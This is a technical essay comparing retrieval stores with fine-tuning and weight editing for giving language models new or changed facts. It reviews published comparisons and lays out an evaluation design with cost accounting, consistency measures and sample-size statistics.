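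From step 2 onwards, the evaluator should record which old city appears in a response. "Brennick" suggests that the system still holds the original belief, while "Tallis" suggests that it updated after the first move but not the second. The evaluator should also repeat the questions about other updated companies after every step. In medical tests, *MedKIT* (2026) found that continued training brought the largest immediate gains but then lost 20 to 30 points on earlier updates, while retrieval stayed stable.

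Two simple programs provide baselines. One always answers with the city in the last document received, and fails at step 3. The other uses the document with the latest date and gets every question about the present right. If a system does worse than the second program on direct questions, it has failed to identify the current document. If it matches that program on direct questions but still plans journeys to the wrong city, it can state the current location but fails to use it in planning.

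## What side-by-side comparisons have held equal and what they found

A retrieval system may answer more questions correctly than a trained model because of how each received the facts, or because one of them received more text, used more computing power, or was trained on the kind of question in the test. A matched comparison rules out these other explanations by using the same information, base model and questions for both methods, under stated budgets.

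Each of the following studies holds some of these factors equal, but not all. They mostly count correct answers, whereas Slocum and colleagues' comparison of belief depth measured how firmly a model holds a fact. All of them used models much less capable than the best current ones.

### The same invented facts in the prompt or in training

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented material in two ways. They either put the training documents in the prompt before the test question, or fine-tuned the model on the documents for 200 to 1,000 steps and then asked the question alone. In both cases, they checked whether the model gave the correct completion a higher probability than the wrong ones.

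| Material | Test | Prompt compared with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 sentences about Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities | Name the person from the description, after seeing the name first | Almost perfect, against almost zero |
| 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Reverse the comparison | Better, by a smaller margin |
| 69 pairs of statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" | Draw the conclusion | Much better |
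| 2,200 short articles about 110 categories, with nonsense words for the real ones | Rewordings, reversals, two-step deductions, and inferences about a category when only its parent category is known | Better overall, but hardly at all on the last type |

The fine-tuned model's score of almost zero on the celebrities is worse than the 25% expected from guessing. The model always chose a name it had learned to produce at the end of a sentence, and the correct names had appeared only at the beginning. The wrong options offered in the test therefore made the failure look more extreme, but the model clearly had not learned to reverse the facts.

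On the articles, ordinary fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance even on reversals, probably because other facts helped. A model trained on "birds include eagles" can more easily infer that eagles are birds if it was also trained on the fact that eagles have wings. Similarly, "Which company has its head office in Tallis?" may be easier for a model whose training documents also describe Korvane's staff travelling on the Tallis trams.

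Lampinen and colleagues then had a language model work out consequences of the facts before training. The model reworded and reversed single sentences. It also read the whole training set and wrote down what followed from each document combined with the rest. Fine-tuning on the original text plus these inferences did about as well on the celebrities as putting the facts in the prompt. It did better on the comparisons, the pairs of statements, and many of the questions about the articles.

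The extra text added no outside information, but it took more computation and probably included many of the statements in the test. The instructions for rewriting single sentences gave reversals as examples. A model trained on "glon are less dangerous than femp" doesn't have to reverse anything to answer a test question about it. The result is good evidence that training can supply the consequences of a fact if someone writes them out first, as Dong and colleagues found with weight edits, but weaker evidence that the trained model can derive new ones.

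Other differences put the prompt at a disadvantage. For the largest document sets, the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents, because the model performed poorly with longer prompts. The documents overlapped, but the prompt may still have lacked some facts needed to answer a question. Nonsense words also seem harder for the model to use from a prompt. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, accuracy with the prompt fell substantially. Fine-tuning may make such words more familiar to the model.

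The results also depended on model size. On a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, putting the facts in the prompt worked less well than ordinary fine-tuning on some tests, including the two-step deductions. Fine-tuning with added inferences still did well.

For Korvane, this study covers only part of what a retrieval system has to do. The documents were already in the prompt, so the system did not have to search for them. The invented facts also did not replace any earlier ones.

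### Retrieving past experiences

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) asked in *Latent learning* whether a model can use something it has read for a purpose it has never practised. The name comes from experiments from the 1920s to the 1940s in which rats ignored the food in a maze when they weren't hungry, but ran straight to it when put back in the maze once they were hungry.

The researchers trained small models from scratch, with and without retrieval. They gave the retrieval models three to seven earlier documents or episodes before each task, making sure at least one was relevant. They did not train these models to predict the retrieved text, so both kinds of model learned from the same number of tokens.

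One test used codebooks, each pairing 40 input symbols with output symbols. For some codebooks, certain pairs appeared in the definition but never in a training example of encoding. The models without retrieval could recite the definition, and could encode with those pairs when the definition was in the prompt, but they scored close to zero when they had to encode from memory. The models with retrieval did very well. Results were similar on 200 held-out reversals of relations between 1,000 invented entities.

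Retrieval's advantage was smaller on more complex material. On a larger version of the nonsense articles, the models without retrieval did fairly well when they could infer the answer from similar entities, and retrieval helped only to a limited extent when the researchers removed most of those clues. In a simulated maze, retrieval helped agents find objects that had never been their goal in training, but the agents still often failed.

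Neither retrieving irrelevant documents nor training the other models on more text helped much, so it is unlikely that retrieval helped merely by adding text.

Even guaranteed retrieval helped little unless the model had learned to reason from its prompt. Some of the training documents for the reversals stated a fact and its reverse together. Without these documents, the retrieval models reached only about 12% on the held-out reversals. They reached about 6% on the codebooks without the corresponding examples. Large assistants got a lot of practice reasoning from their prompts in their original training, so this is probably less of a problem for them.

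Unlike training on written-out consequences, retrieval doesn't require a developer to think of each consequence beforehand. A system that stores the notice of Korvane's move can work out the currency of the office rent when someone asks, provided that its search finds the notice.

### Half a million updates from Wikidata

Thede and colleagues did test the search. They compared retrieval, LoRA and several weight-editing methods on five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using all of WikiBigEdit's question-answer pairs in eight successive batches.

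For retrieval, they stored each training question with its answer. The software compared the embedding of a new question with those of the stored questions and put the two closest pairs into the prompt. For LoRA, they trained an adapter on the same pairs, with ten passes through each batch. They also tried merging, in which the model after each batch is a weighted average,

new weights = 0.75 × (weights before the batch) + 0.25 × (weights after training on it).

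The table averages the results of the five models over all eight batches.

| Questions | Before any update | Retrieval | LoRA | LoRA with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording as in training | 45.4% | 97.1% | 52.8% | 63.3% |
| Plain rewordings | 43.3% | 84.3% | 47.2% | 58.3% |
| Rewordings in the voice of a character | 37.7% | 72.6% | 39.2% | 53.2% |
| Two-step questions | 40.1% | 48.6% | 36.7% | 47.4% |
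| Preserved facts | 45.0% | 54.1% | 37.7% | 55.7% |

Thede and colleagues also report 78.64% for retrieval on plain rewordings. That figure may describe the end of the sequence, when the store was fullest. The averages for LoRA without merging are low partly because training badly damaged one of the five models.

Retrieval was far ahead on questions about single facts, but the test favored it because the store held questions paired with their answers. For Korvane, the store would contain "In which city is Korvane's head office?" with "Tallis" beside it. The first row of the table then tests little more than whether the software can find an identical question, and the second whether it can find a similar one. If the store held Korvane's notice instead, the software would have to match the question to a document, and the generator would have to find the answer in it.

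On two-step questions, retrieval's advantage nearly disappeared. The search found the first fact in fewer than half of the cases and both facts in only 10%. For example, a question about who makes the product that podcasts are named after does not mention the iPod, so it doesn't closely resemble the stored question about the iPod's manufacturer. There was also room for only two results, so a single irrelevant one meant that a needed fact was missing.

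Even when the search found both facts, the models did about as well as when it found only the first. The much larger models in ImplicitHop answered every two-step question when the facts were in the prompt, so a newer generator would probably do better here if the search found both facts.

The small gains on two-step questions, 7 to 9 points, may not come from the new facts. Scores on preserved facts rose by 9 points with retrieval and 11 with merging, although the updates should not have changed those answers. Perhaps the question-answer pairs taught the models what kind of answer to give on the test. That effect could explain the entire gain on two-step questions.

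Computing time was also unequal. Retrieval roughly doubled the time the models took to process a question. LoRA added almost none, but it required training after every batch. In a smaller experiment, retrieving more pairs improved accuracy on rewordings, but retrieving 100 pairs took three times as long as retrieving one. Thede and colleagues conclude that merged LoRA is a competitive choice if answering time can't increase.

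Neither route was completely stable. As the store filled, retrieval became less accurate on rewordings from earlier batches. LoRA without merging did well for about the first 100,000 updates and then declined, a slower version of the forgetting in O'Neill and colleagues' twenty-fact study. Merging largely prevented this decline. Three editing methods, ROME, R-ROME and MEMIT, ruined the model within a few hundred updates. WISE, an editing method designed for long sequences, returned to the original model's accuracy within 10,000 updates.

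Thede is also the lead author of *MedKIT*, which compares 12 methods of adding facts, including three forms of retrieval, on models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. The facts were 283 findings from 2025 onwards about which of two cancer treatments works better. Most methods did well on the original question and on rewordings of it, but less well when the question named the treatments in the opposite order. No method meaningfully improved the models' answers when they had to compare the treatments in their own words or recommend one. The gap between stating a new fact and using it therefore also appears outside Wikidata trivia, and retrieval did not close it.

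### A common protocol for eight methods

The comparisons so far use different measures, which makes it hard to set one method beside another. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) proposes a protocol that suits any method. A system goes through K stages of new material, and after each stage it takes the tests for every stage, including those still to come. The scores form a forgetting matrix, in which R(i, j) is the score on test j after stage i, and R(0, j) is the original model's score. Two averages summarise it:

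backward transfer = [1 / (K − 1)] × Σ [R(K, k) − R(k, k)], for k = 1 to K − 1

forward transfer = [1 / (K − 1)] × Σ [R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k)], for k = 2 to K.

Backward transfer is the final score on each earlier test minus the score just after that test's own stage, so a negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer measures how much earlier stages help with a test before the system has received that test's material. Suppose a system gets these scores.

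| After | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Stage 1 | 80% | 7% | 5% |
| Stage 2 | 60% | 82% | 9% |
| Stage 3 | 50% | 70% | 84% |

Its backward transfer is [(50 − 80) + (70 − 82)] / 2, or −21 points. Its forward transfer is [(7 − 5) + (9 − 5)] / 2, or 3 points.

Both numbers are easy to misread when the material consists of facts. Learning that Korvane has moved can't help a system predict where another company will move next month, so positive forward transfer probably means that the system has learned the format of the answers. If stage 3 replaces a fact from stage 1, the system ought to stop giving the old answer. The evaluator has to correct the answer key for test 1 before scoring it again, or a successful update will count as forgetting.

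The researchers applied the protocol to eight methods, all starting from Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off.

| Type | Methods | What changes between stages |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt optimisation | GEPA, ACE | A prompt or a set of notes that software rewrites |
| Supervised training | SFT, SDFT | All the weights. SDFT also keeps the model close to its previous version |
| Reinforcement learning | GRPO, SDPO | All the weights, according to how well sampled answers score |
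| Context compression | Cartridges, In-place TTT | A small trained component, or a limited set of weights |

Of these methods, GEPA and ACE are the closest to ordinary retrieval, but they put the same text before every question, so the study compares retrieval with training only indirectly.

For one task, researchers compared four snapshots of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, which gave three training stages with 500 changed facts each. After each stage, they tested 50 changed facts and 50 that had stayed the same throughout.

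GEPA scored highest on changed facts, with 0.18 in the first stage and 0.24 in the third, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on stable facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the original model without a matching loss on stable facts, but that gain amounts to less than one question on a 50-question test.

Most of this apparent trade-off disappeared when the researchers cleaned the data. Many of the "changes" had been edits to formatting or list order, a problem shared by other datasets drawn from Wikidata. The researchers kept only relations with a clear, single answer and had a language model check that each change was real. They also gave partial credit for partly correct answers. SDFT then showed no losses on stable facts, and SDPO showed almost none. SFT did not damage stable facts either, but neither SFT nor SDFT learned the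 changed facts. GRPO and SDPO both scored about 0.22 on changed facts in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the original model. These results come from a single run.

The protocol calls for equal computing budgets, but the methods received quite different treatment:

- The four methods that train all the weights saw each of the 500 facts as a question-answer pair in a single pass, which took about 16 training steps. Slocum and colleagues' model usually needed thousands of documents to adopt one false fact, so poor results after such light training are weak evidence against training in general.
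- Cartridges and In-place TTT learned from about 528 full Wikipedia articles per stage. For Cartridges, a model first turned the articles into 8,192 question-answer pairs. Its articles also covered the subjects of the stable facts, which may have helped it preserve them.
- GEPA selected prompts by their accuracy on validation questions about changed facts. If these were the same questions that produced its reported score, its lead is partly an effect of practising on the test.

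The 50 changed facts in each test are also listed separately from the 500 used for training. If the two sets don't overlap, the trained models never received the facts they were tested on, and low scores would be expected.

Rankings also changed with the type of task, so a method that preserves skills won't necessarily be good at replacing facts. When the model learned tool use, finance and biology in turn, SDFT was the only method that finished at or above the original score on all three. GEPA improved by almost 40% on finance but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. GRPO did well on changed facts but got worse at predicting share prices from company reports, where luck decides many of the outcomes, which makes the reward unreliable.

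### Multi-step questions about events in 2024

*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events of 2024 to compare retrieval with two kinds of training. The questions, which language models generated from Wikipedia text, were designed to require several facts. The table gives accuracy for three models with 7 billion parameters, whose original training included no text from 2024. Random guessing would score 25%.

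| Method | Mistral | Llama 2 | Llama 2, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.6% | 27.8% | 32.6% |
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 32.0% | 32.9% | 39.2% |
| Retrieval from the articles | 65.4% | 67.2% | 75.3% |
| Supervised training on questions | 81.3% | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Supervised training performed best, but its training material differed from that of the other methods. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 each wrote two questions about every 200-token passage. The researchers trained on DeepSeek-R1's questions and tested on GPT-4's, so the supervised models had usually practised on two questions about the passage being tested, with the right answers marked. These models also had a new output layer that only chose among the answer options.

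Much of the gain may have come from learning the test's format, though it is hard to tell how much. The same kind of training raised accuracy on QASC, an older set of school science questions, from 34–46% to 78–87%, even though much of that science must already have been in the models' original training data.

The comparison between retrieval and continued pretraining is more closely matched, because both used the same articles. But retrieval still had advantages. Its prompts included three worked examples, which can help models like these handle multiple-choice questions. Training also cut off every text after 300 tokens, although the researchers had divided the articles into overlapping pieces of 1,000 tokens. If the limit applied to those pieces, the model trained on less than half of the text. Even without that limit, continued pretraining on plain articles, without rewordings or questions,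 is a weak form of training.

Retrieval did better here than on Thede and colleagues' two-step questions, probably because of where the facts were. Each question about 2024 came from a single short passage, so one successful search could supply everything the model needed. The software also retrieved 20 pieces of text, reranked them with a second model and kept four. In WikiBigEdit, the two facts were in separate entries, and the software kept only two.

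### A weight-based memory that beats retrieval

In Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory*, weights come out ahead of a store. Their system, TMEM, writes an agent's recent experience into its weights while it works:

1. The agent works normally until its conversation reaches a set length, such as 4,096 tokens.
2. The model writes question-answer pairs about what has happened, including facts, plans and preferences.
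3. The software trains a small LoRA adapter on these pairs for five passes.
4. It deletes the conversation, and the agent continues with the changed weights.

TMEM trains only B in the LoRA correction BA, where both matrices are usually trainable. It fixes A in advance, using the directions in which the original weight matrix has its strongest effect. This makes better use of a few training steps than starting from random directions.

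Ren and colleagues used two Qwen3 models to compare TMEM against no memory, a running summary, and retrieval by A-Mem. The table shows results on LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S, two sets of questions about long conversations. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how much the words of each answer overlap with those of the correct one.

| Memory | LoCoMo, 4B model | LoCoMo, 8B model | LongMemEval-S, 4B model | LongMemEval-S, 8B model |
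|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3 | 18.5 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Summary | 20.7 | 24.3 | 36.5 | 31.7 |
| Retrieval | 25.7 | 20.9 | 29.2 | 29.0 |
| TMEM | 25.7 | 26.8 | 41.2 | 41.9 |

TMEM's lead over retrieval is about 12 to 13 points on LongMemEval-S, 0 to 6 points on LoCoMo, and at most 2 points on tasks where the agent had to search for the answers to several questions. The lead grew after all three memory systems received the same reinforcement learning.

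The form of the training text made more difference than the choice between training facts into the weights and retrieving them from a store. With an adapter trained on the raw conversation, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 10.4 on LongMemEval-S, far below its score with retrieval. Training on a summary gave 35.4, and training on question-answer pairs gave 41.2. The pairs resemble the test, which also consists of questions with short answers.

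TMEM was not compared with a searchable store of the same question-answer pairs, so its advantage over A-Mem may come from the pairs rather than the weights. WikiBigEdit gave such pairs to both retrieval and LoRA, and retrieval did better by a wide margin.

TMEM may also have had better settings than the other memory systems. The researchers used the conversation length that worked best for TMEM on each of the two tests. If they tuned the other systems less carefully, part of TMEM's lead comes from that difference in tuning.

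TMEM took less time than retrieval on an episode of LongMemEval-S (6.6 seconds compared with 15.3) but needed more graphics memory (22.9 gigabytes compared with 13.2).

These results concern memory within one long task, and the averages don't separate facts that changed during a conversation from facts that were only mentioned once. On a task where newer facts replaced older ones, *Harness the Memory* found that most external stores outperformed an adapter. TMEM is good evidence that weights can hold recent information well enough to be useful, but it doesn't show whether they would replace "Brennick" with "Tallis" more reliably than a store.

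### Why the apparent winners differ

In most of these studies, the best-performing method received information in a form that suited the test, or skipped a step that would be difficult in practice.

| Comparison | Ahead | What probably helped |
|---|---|---|
| Lampinen and colleagues, original facts | Prompt over fine-tuning | The documents were already in the prompt, so no search could fail |
| Lampinen and colleagues, with added inferences | Fine-tuning, on many tests | The training text probably stated many of the tested consequences |
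| Lampinen and colleagues, past experiences | Retrieval | The researchers guaranteed a relevant document |
| Thede and colleagues, single facts | Retrieval | The store held the training questions themselves |
| Thede and colleagues, two-step questions | Retrieval and merged LoRA almost equal | The search found both facts in only 10% of cases |
| *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, changed facts | GEPA at first, GRPO and SDPO after cleaning | Faulty items, unequal inputs and only one pass of training |
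| Yang and colleagues | Supervised training, then retrieval | Practice questions about the same passages, in the format of the test |
| Ren and colleagues | Weight-based memory | The weights learned from question-answer pairs, which the store did not contain |

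## Designing a matched comparison of memory and weight updates

An evaluator comparing retrieval with training can ask which method makes better use of the same information, or which complete system works better at the same cost. Each question needs its own experiment, and the answers can differ.

### Same information or same cost

To compare how well retrieval and training use information, the evaluator gives both the same text and lets their costs differ. If the aim is to compare complete systems, the evaluator instead sets a spending limit and lets the developers of each system prepare the text as they like.

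One experiment can't both give the two systems the same text and compare them as developers would actually build them, because storing a fact costs much less than training a model on it thoroughly. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 per fact for a language model to write 40,000 training documents, while adding Korvane's one-page notice to a store costs almost nothing. With a limit of $10 per fact, the training developers could afford about 5,000 documents, and the retrieval developers would probably spend the money on something else, such as a better search model. The systems would cost the same but contain different text. Giving both systems all 40,000 documents would make the text equal, but the retrieval developers might never have bought those documents. Training could therefore do better than retrieval under the $10 limit but worse when both systems have the same documents.

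The plan below is for the same-information comparison, with notes on what changes when cost is fixed.

### The arms

An arm is one version of the system in the experiment. Every arm uses the same base model and answers the same questions.

| Arm | What the system has when it answers |
|---|---|
| No update | The original model and the question |
| Fact in prompt | The original model, with one correct sentence about the fact in its prompt |
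| Retrieval, raw documents | A store of the source documents, which the system has to search |
| Retrieval, expanded documents | The same store plus generated documents about each fact |
| Guaranteed retrieval | The better of the two stores, with software that makes sure a correct document reaches the prompt |
| Training, raw documents | Weights trained on the source documents |
| Training, expanded documents | Weights trained on the source documents and the generated ones |
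| Both routes | The better trained weights and the better store |
| Irrelevant documents in the prompt | The original model, with documents about other companies |
| Irrelevant documents in training | Weights trained on documents about other companies |

Each useful comparison changes one thing.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Fact in prompt minus no update | The room for improvement |
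| Fact in prompt minus guaranteed retrieval | The difficulty of using whole documents instead of one sentence |
| Guaranteed minus ordinary retrieval | Failures of the search |
| Expanded minus raw documents, within one route | The value of the generated text to that route |
| Either route minus its irrelevant-documents arm | The information about the facts, apart from other effects of the method |
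| Better retrieval arm minus better training arm | The difference between the routes when both have access to the same text |
| Both routes minus the better single route | What the second route adds |

The irrelevant documents are necessary because training can change a model's answers even when the text contains nothing about the test facts. For example, the model may learn to give shorter answers or to say "I don't know" less often. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) faced the same problem when measuring whether fine-tuning on harmful medical advice made models more self-interested. It compared each of these models with a copy fine-tuned on correct answers to the same medical questions. Both had received the same amount of training, so a difference between them came from the harmful content.

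For Korvane, the control documents should be notices about companies outside the test, and should match the real documents in style, length and number. If the expanded documents include questions with answers, the control documents should too, so that the model learns the same answer format from both.

There is some evidence that the benefits of retrieval and training can add to each other. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on synthetic documents generated from a small collection of texts. The model's accuracy on questions about the collection rose from 39.49% to 56.22%. This was more than 80% of the gain from retrieval, even though the search nearly always found the right text. Retrieval also worked better with the trained model than with the original. However, the experiment only added knowledge. If a fact changed, a developer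 using both methods would have to update it in both the weights and the texts used for retrieval.

### Keeping the routes equal

Memory and weight updates should both use the same source documents with the same dates, including old brochures and documents about unrelated companies. Neither should lose any text. In earlier comparisons, one prompt held only an eighth of the documents, and one training program cut off every text after 300 tokens.

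The best way to split documents may differ between retrieval and training, and between datasets. Lampinen and colleagues found that splitting training documents into single sentences often greatly improved fine-tuning, but it made ordinary fine-tuning worse on their articles about nonsense categories. It is fairer to choose a split for each method from the same list of options than to impose one split on both.

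If a model writes text for one route, the other route should have access to it. Rewrites of Korvane's notice made for training should also go into the store, and notes that a memory system makes from the documents should be available for training. Otherwise, the comparison may measure the value of the generated text, as TMEM's comparison with retrieval may have done. But thousands of near-copies could make a store harder to search, so experimenters should be free to leave the generated text out of either route if that route does better without it.

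The model that writes this text should see only the source documents. If it adds that Tallis is in Ostria, which the notice doesn't mention, it reveals the answer to an implication question.

Tuning methods equally means putting the same effort into tuning each one, which may lead to different settings. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, three training methods used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ on a sequence of unrelated tasks, but supervised fine-tuning used 10⁻⁶ because the higher rate made the model collapse within about one stage. In *Harness the Memory*, Huang and colleagues instead took each memory method's settings from its original implementation and did no tuning for particular tests. They acknowledge that this compares methods as their developers configured them, and that the methods' budgets are not matched.

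A simple rule is to allow retrieval and training 20 trial runs each, using 50 development facts that are set aside for tuning and excluded from the final test. Researchers can use the same facts to choose which store and which trained weights enter the main comparison. O'Neill and colleagues used five development facts to choose a learning rate for full fine-tuning.

The evaluator should set the same reasoning token limit for both routes and run the test with reasoning on and off. In Kaplan's experiment, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on medical advice that was 75% harmful. Its share of unselfish answers was 1.2 points lower than its comparison model's when both reasoned first, and 30.4 points lower with reasoning off. A newly trained fact might also show up in only one of these modes.

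Both routes should receive later updates in the same order, with old and new facts tested after each update, as in the protocol that produces a forgetting matrix. A developer can add a notice to a store within minutes but might retrain a model once a month. Testing in the same-information comparison starts once both routes have finished updating, but the same-cost comparison includes the delay, because users keep asking questions while the old model is still running.

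Someone who works on neither the retrieval route nor the training route should write the test questions and keep them hidden until all the settings are final. Software should also search the training text and the retrieval store for close copies of those questions.

### Counting the cost

The computation for preparation covers generating text, building the store, training, and every trial run, even failed ones. In *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025) found that several ways of fine-tuning a retrieval system improved its answers about equally but took very different amounts of computation. The best choice depended partly on whether developers had to search for good learning rates, so tuning belongs in the total. The computation per question covers retrieval, the text the model reads, its reasoning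 and its answer.

Huang and colleagues separately measure the resources used to write to memory, read from it and manage it. On one set of questions about long conversations, two stores that used a language model to organise their entries took roughly 56,000 to 70,000 seconds in total, mostly for writing. The simplest stores generally took under 5,000. Timing only the answers would have missed most of that difference. Another store built its index only when the first question arrived, so its average time per question was much longer than its time for later questions.

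They report computing time and tokens separately, because training an adapter mainly uses processor time, while most stores use tokens from a second language model. This is good practice for the same-information comparison, but a same-cost comparison needs a single unit. Money works if the evaluator also publishes the quantities and prices. Such figures are rare; only 11 of the 52 memory systems that Huang and colleagues surveyed came with any measure of efficiency.

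Preparation and questions need separate totals because the cheaper system depends on how much people use it:

total cost = preparation cost + (number of questions × cost per question).

Suppose a store costs $40 to prepare and $0.006 per question, partly because retrieved passages make every prompt longer. A trained model costs $4,000 to prepare and $0.002 per question. The trained model costs $3,960 more to prepare and saves $0.004 per question, so the store is cheaper up to 990,000 questions. If the facts change every month and the developer pays both preparation costs again each time, the trained model is cheaper only if it answers more than 990,000 questions a month.

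### Reading an invented result

Suppose the experiment produces the following accuracies on questions about new facts under strict grading. The evaluator scores questions about preserved facts and earlier dates separately, because the original model can already answer many of them.

| Arm | Accuracy | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 5% | 0 |
| Irrelevant documents in the prompt | 4% | −0.01 |
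| Irrelevant documents in training | 8% | 0.04 |
| Training, raw documents | 35% | 0.35 |
| Training, expanded documents | 60% | 0.65 |
| Retrieval, raw documents | 72% | 0.79 |
| Retrieval, expanded documents | 75% | 0.82 |
| Both routes | 80% | 0.88 |
| Guaranteed retrieval | 86% | 0.95 |
| Fact in prompt | 90% | 1 |

The normalized score is the share of the possible improvement that an arm achieves. With a floor of 5 and a ceiling of 90, the memory arm scores (75 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 0.82, and the weight-update arm scores (60 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 0.65.

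Normalizing can't change which route scores higher, since both have the same floor and ceiling. It is more useful for comparing kinds of question with different floors and ceilings.

A model could score 0.65 by answering every question about some facts and none about others, or by answering some questions about every fact, so the score doesn't mean that the weights contain 65% of the facts. The score can also exceed 1, because fine-tuning on written-out inferences can work better than putting the facts in the prompt, as it did on several of Lampinen and colleagues' tests.

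The other arms help explain the 15-point gap between the routes. The generated documents added 25 points to training and 3 to retrieval, so the training result depends heavily on how good those documents are. Guaranteed retrieval scored 11 points higher than ordinary retrieval, so a perfect search would add roughly that much. Training on irrelevant documents gained 3 points over no update, so about 52 of the 55 points that expanded training gained came from information about the facts.

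### Comparing consistency when accuracy differs

A retrieval system may look more consistent than a system with updated weights only because it is more accurate. Suppose the evaluator asks about each fact in two wordings, and the retrieval system answers each wording correctly 75% of the time, compared with 60% for the system with updated weights. The table shows this case for 100 facts.

| | Memory | Weights |
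|---|---|---|
| Right in both wordings | 60 | 43 |
| Wrong in both wordings | 10 | 23 |
| Right in only one | 30 | 34 |
| Agreement on right or wrong | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Agreement expected from accuracy alone | 0.625 | 0.52 |
| κ | 0.20 | 0.29 |

Memory has higher raw agreement than weights (0.70 versus 0.66), but if errors were independent, agreement would still be 0.625 for memory and 0.52 for weights. Cohen's kappa corrects for this and is higher for weights, at (0.66 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.29, than for memory, at (0.70 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625) = 0.20.

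A user would still be better off with memory, which is right in both wordings for 60 facts instead of 43. Kappa measures only how closely success on one wording is associated with success on the other, beyond the agreement expected from accuracy alone. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* gives kappa a concrete meaning when accuracy is the same on both wordings. If the system copied its result from one wording to the other for some share of the facts, and was right or wrong independently on the rest, kappa would equal that share.

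The flip rate of Faghih and colleagues has the same problem. It is the share of correct answers to the original wording that become wrong under most rewordings. With a single rewording, the rate here is 15/75, or 20%, for memory and 17/60, or 28%, for weights. If errors were independent across the two wordings, the rates would be 25% and 40%, so weights have the higher rate partly because they are less accurate.

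The evaluator could also make the accuracies equal by using development facts to find a weaker retriever that lowers the memory system's accuracy to about 60%. They would then compare the two systems' consistency on the test facts. This method needs no statistical correction, but its results describe a retrieval system that nobody would deploy.

Tests with fewer possible answers also produce more agreement by chance. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) rescales agreement so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1. Agreement of 80% becomes 0.60 when chance agreement is 50%, and 0.73 when it is 25%.

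All these consistency figures need confidence intervals. In simulations for *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, the 95% interval for kappa was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. With a few hundred facts, kappas of 0.20 and 0.29 would therefore not show that weights depend less on wording.

### Pairing, resampling and sample size

Both routes are tested on the same facts, so the evaluator can compare them one fact at a time. If the system answers 90% of the Korvane questions correctly using memory and 60% using updated weights, the difference for Korvane is 30 points. The main result is the average of these differences over all the facts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing wherever possible because it removes shared variation, such as some facts being hard under both routes. If the two routes' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing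 halves the variance of the difference.

The evaluator should resample whole facts, because answers about one fact are related. When Miller allowed for such groups of questions in existing tests, the standard error of one model's score became up to three times larger. The resampling has four steps:

1. Draw facts at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the study.
2. For each one drawn, keep all its questions, wordings and repeated runs, with the answers from every arm.
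3. Recalculate the average difference between the routes, along with the floor, the ceiling and the normalized scores.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

The number of facts to test follows from

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²,

where s is the standard deviation of the per-fact differences and d is the difference the evaluator wants to detect. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of that size. If s is 35 points and d is 5 points, n is 7.84 × 1,225/25, or about 384 facts.

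Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many facts, about 1,537. If the standard deviation were 25 points, 196 facts would be enough to detect a 5-point difference, so the standard deviation is worth estimating from the development facts first. At Slocum and colleagues' price of $80 per fact, generating documents for 384 facts would cost about $31,000.

Asking about each fact in more ways can't replace testing more facts, but taking several answers to each question can reduce random variation. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, taking ten answers to each question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour being measured.

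The formula accounts for random variation in the choice of facts but not in training. The same training run affects all the facts trained into one model, so each training arm needs several runs with different random seeds. All arms should also run on the same server. In Kaplan's study, scores for an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, which is too much when the aim is to detect a 5-point difference.

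Kaplan also recommends a null test, in which the same system answers every question twice. The true difference is zero, so about 5% of the 95% intervals should exclude zero by chance. On the self-interest questions, 2 of 40 did. A much higher share would mean the intervals are too narrow.

Ten arms make 45 possible pairs, and some will probably differ by chance. The software library *evalci* (2026) can apply Holm's correction to every pair, including those nobody plans to report. An evaluator who names one main comparison in advance can test it at the 5% level and correct the other 44. The smallest of those 44 p-values must be below 0.05/44 to count as significant, the next below 0.05/43, and so on until one misses its threshold.

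### Two objections

A single equal budget could be criticised as arbitrary, so the evaluator can repeat the same-cost experiment at several limits, such as $1, $10 and $100 per fact. A limit of $10 might favour retrieval, for example, while $100 might let training catch up. If the same route leads at every limit, the exact budget matters little. If the lead changes, the budget at which it changes is the most useful result, since developers can compare it with their own. Prices also change, so other people need the published quantities to recalculate the costs.

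The same-information comparison is less open to this objection because each route can use the resources it needs. The evaluator still has to choose how much to tune, and can test that choice by doubling the number of trial runs and checking whether either route keeps improving on the development facts.

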